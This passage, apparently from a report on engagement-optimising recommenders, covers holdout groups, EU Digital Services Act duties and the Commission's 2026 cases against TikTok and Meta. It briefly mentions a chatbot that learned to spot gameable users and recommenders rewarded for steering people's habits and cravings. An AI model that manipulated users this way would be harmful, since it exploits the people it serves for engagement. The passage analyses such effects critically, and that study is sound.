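The restriction also has to cover indirect evidence, such as the cues Williams and colleagues' chatbot used to identify gameable users. In a feed, the hours when someone watches may reveal as much as a profile.

Each piece of data that a platform withholds from its recommender also makes ordinary recommendations less accurate. The extreme case is a feed with no personalised ranking, such as the chronological feed that reduced the time people spent on Facebook and Instagram. That reduction is bad for the platform and may or may not be bad for users.

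### Comparison groups and checks before release

These limits don't show whether a feed is changing people. To find out, a platform can keep a small random group of users on a fixed, simpler recommender for a year or more, and regularly ask them and users of the current recommender the same questions about what they want. If the current recommender raises engagement by 1%, keeping 1% of users on the simpler one reduces total engagement by only 0.01%.

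Getting enough answers is a harder problem. In the earlier example, a feed strongly affects only 2% of users, so average feelings towards the other party move by 0.4 points out of 100. Assuming individual scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, a standard test needs about 61,000 answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. At the response rate of the short-video survey, that means showing the question more than 3 million times per group. The largest platforms could do this, but few outside researchers could.

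Comparing the two groups also misses changes that reach everyone. Milli and colleagues point out that a ranking algorithm influences what people post. If it rewards outrage, people post more of it, and users with a chronological feed see those posts too. The difference between the groups would then understate the algorithm's total effect.

A platform could look for problems before release by using the learned user model from the work on penalised preference shifts to forecast a new policy's effects. In simulation, the model was better at ranking policies than at estimating their scores, so its forecasts would be safer for comparing candidates than for deciding whether one is good enough. The platform would still need a comparison group after launch.

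### The controls that European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act makes some of these measures compulsory. Four of its articles matter most for recommenders. The Act classes a service as "very large" if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

| Article | Who must comply | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Online platforms, except small companies | Explain in their terms the main parameters of their recommenders and any options for changing them. Where there are several options, let users switch easily. |
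| 34 | Very large platforms and search engines | Assess systemic risks, including risks to mental health, every year and before launching features likely to have a critical impact on them. Consider how recommenders contribute. |
| 35 | Very large platforms and search engines | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks, which may include testing and adapting recommenders. |
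| 38 | Very large platforms and search engines | Offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling the user. |

Only 0.2% of TikTok users choose the non-personalised feed that Article 38 guarantees, according to an unnamed official of the European Commission, which enforces these rules. The figure comes from mitk.am's *ԵՄ-ն մեղադրում է TikTok-ին «ճագարի անցքեր» ստեղծող ալգորիթմ մշակելու մեջ* (2026), an Armenian news report. The rest may prefer personalised videos, may not know about the option or may never have got round to changing the setting.

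Switching to a chronological feed may also come too late to undo the ranked feed's influence. In the experiment on X, accounts that the ranked feed had led users to follow kept appearing in the chronological feed.

TikTok users can instead tap "not interested" under a video. *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*, from the Society for Computers & Law, summarises the Commission's preliminary view that TikTok gives viewing time more weight than these requests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tap lowers the score of dieting videos by 0.2 and each one watched to the end raises it by 0.15. A user who taps once but can't resist watching two more to the end will then be shown more of them than before. The button would protect her better if it set a fixed rule that no amount of viewing could outweigh.

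TikTok also lets people reset the feed, which then starts learning from their viewing again, as Clubic's *C'est quoi ces « rabbit holes » dans lesquels TikTok enferme ses utilisateurs* explains. A reset erases the recommender's record of the user but doesn't change her preferences. If Maria gets too many clips of a comedian she has always liked, a reset will give her a break until the app learns from her viewing that she likes him. If months of videos have instead given her a new craving, what she watches on the first evening after the reset may be enough to bring the old feed back.

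Time limits have worked better where they were hard to ignore, as in Allcott and colleagues' experiment. The European Commission thinks TikTok's screen-time tools do little because they are easy to dismiss, according to Computer Weekly's *European Commission: TikTok's addictive design breaches EU law*. Allcott and colleagues studied volunteers, so the same limits might be less popular with other users.

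### The cases against TikTok and Meta

That view of the screen-time tools comes from the Commission's preliminary findings of February 2026 on TikTok's addictive design, in which it named infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender. In *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA*, Isola (2026) notes that "addictive design" still has no precise definition and suggests applying the term to a whole service that combines such features to keep people using it. In July the Commission made similar preliminary findings about Facebook and Instagram. It told Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll or risk a fine (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*).

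In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* (6 November 2026), the European Commission objects that the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it TikTok's engagement-based recommender shows them, even when the content concerns sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission considers that TikTok neither assessed this risk properly nor did enough about it. The changes it has in mind include relying more on what users explicitly ask for, no longer using viewing time as a signal, making controls easier to find and testing the algorithm regularly.

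TikTok calls the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and says it gives users direct control, according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. The company can still reply to the findings, and a final decision against it could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission had not yet fined TikTok under the act when it announced the findings. Meta promised at the end of November to simplify the reporting of illegal content, but it is still under investigation for addictive design, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*.

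None of the four articles directly regulates the training horizon. The Commission could still object to a long-horizon objective under Articles 34 and 35 if it created a systemic risk. But its case against TikTok doesn't depend on whether the recommender plans ahead, because a myopic recommender that shows people more of whatever they watched last would produce the same rabbit hole.

Removing viewing time could change the feed more than it reduces the incentive to influence users. If TikTok stopped using viewing time to choose videos but kept training its recommender for long sessions, the recommender would still be rewarded for later viewing. If TikTok also removed viewing time from the reward, it could still train on return visits over the next twenty sessions, as Kuaishou does, which would reward the recommender for getting people into the habit of coming back.
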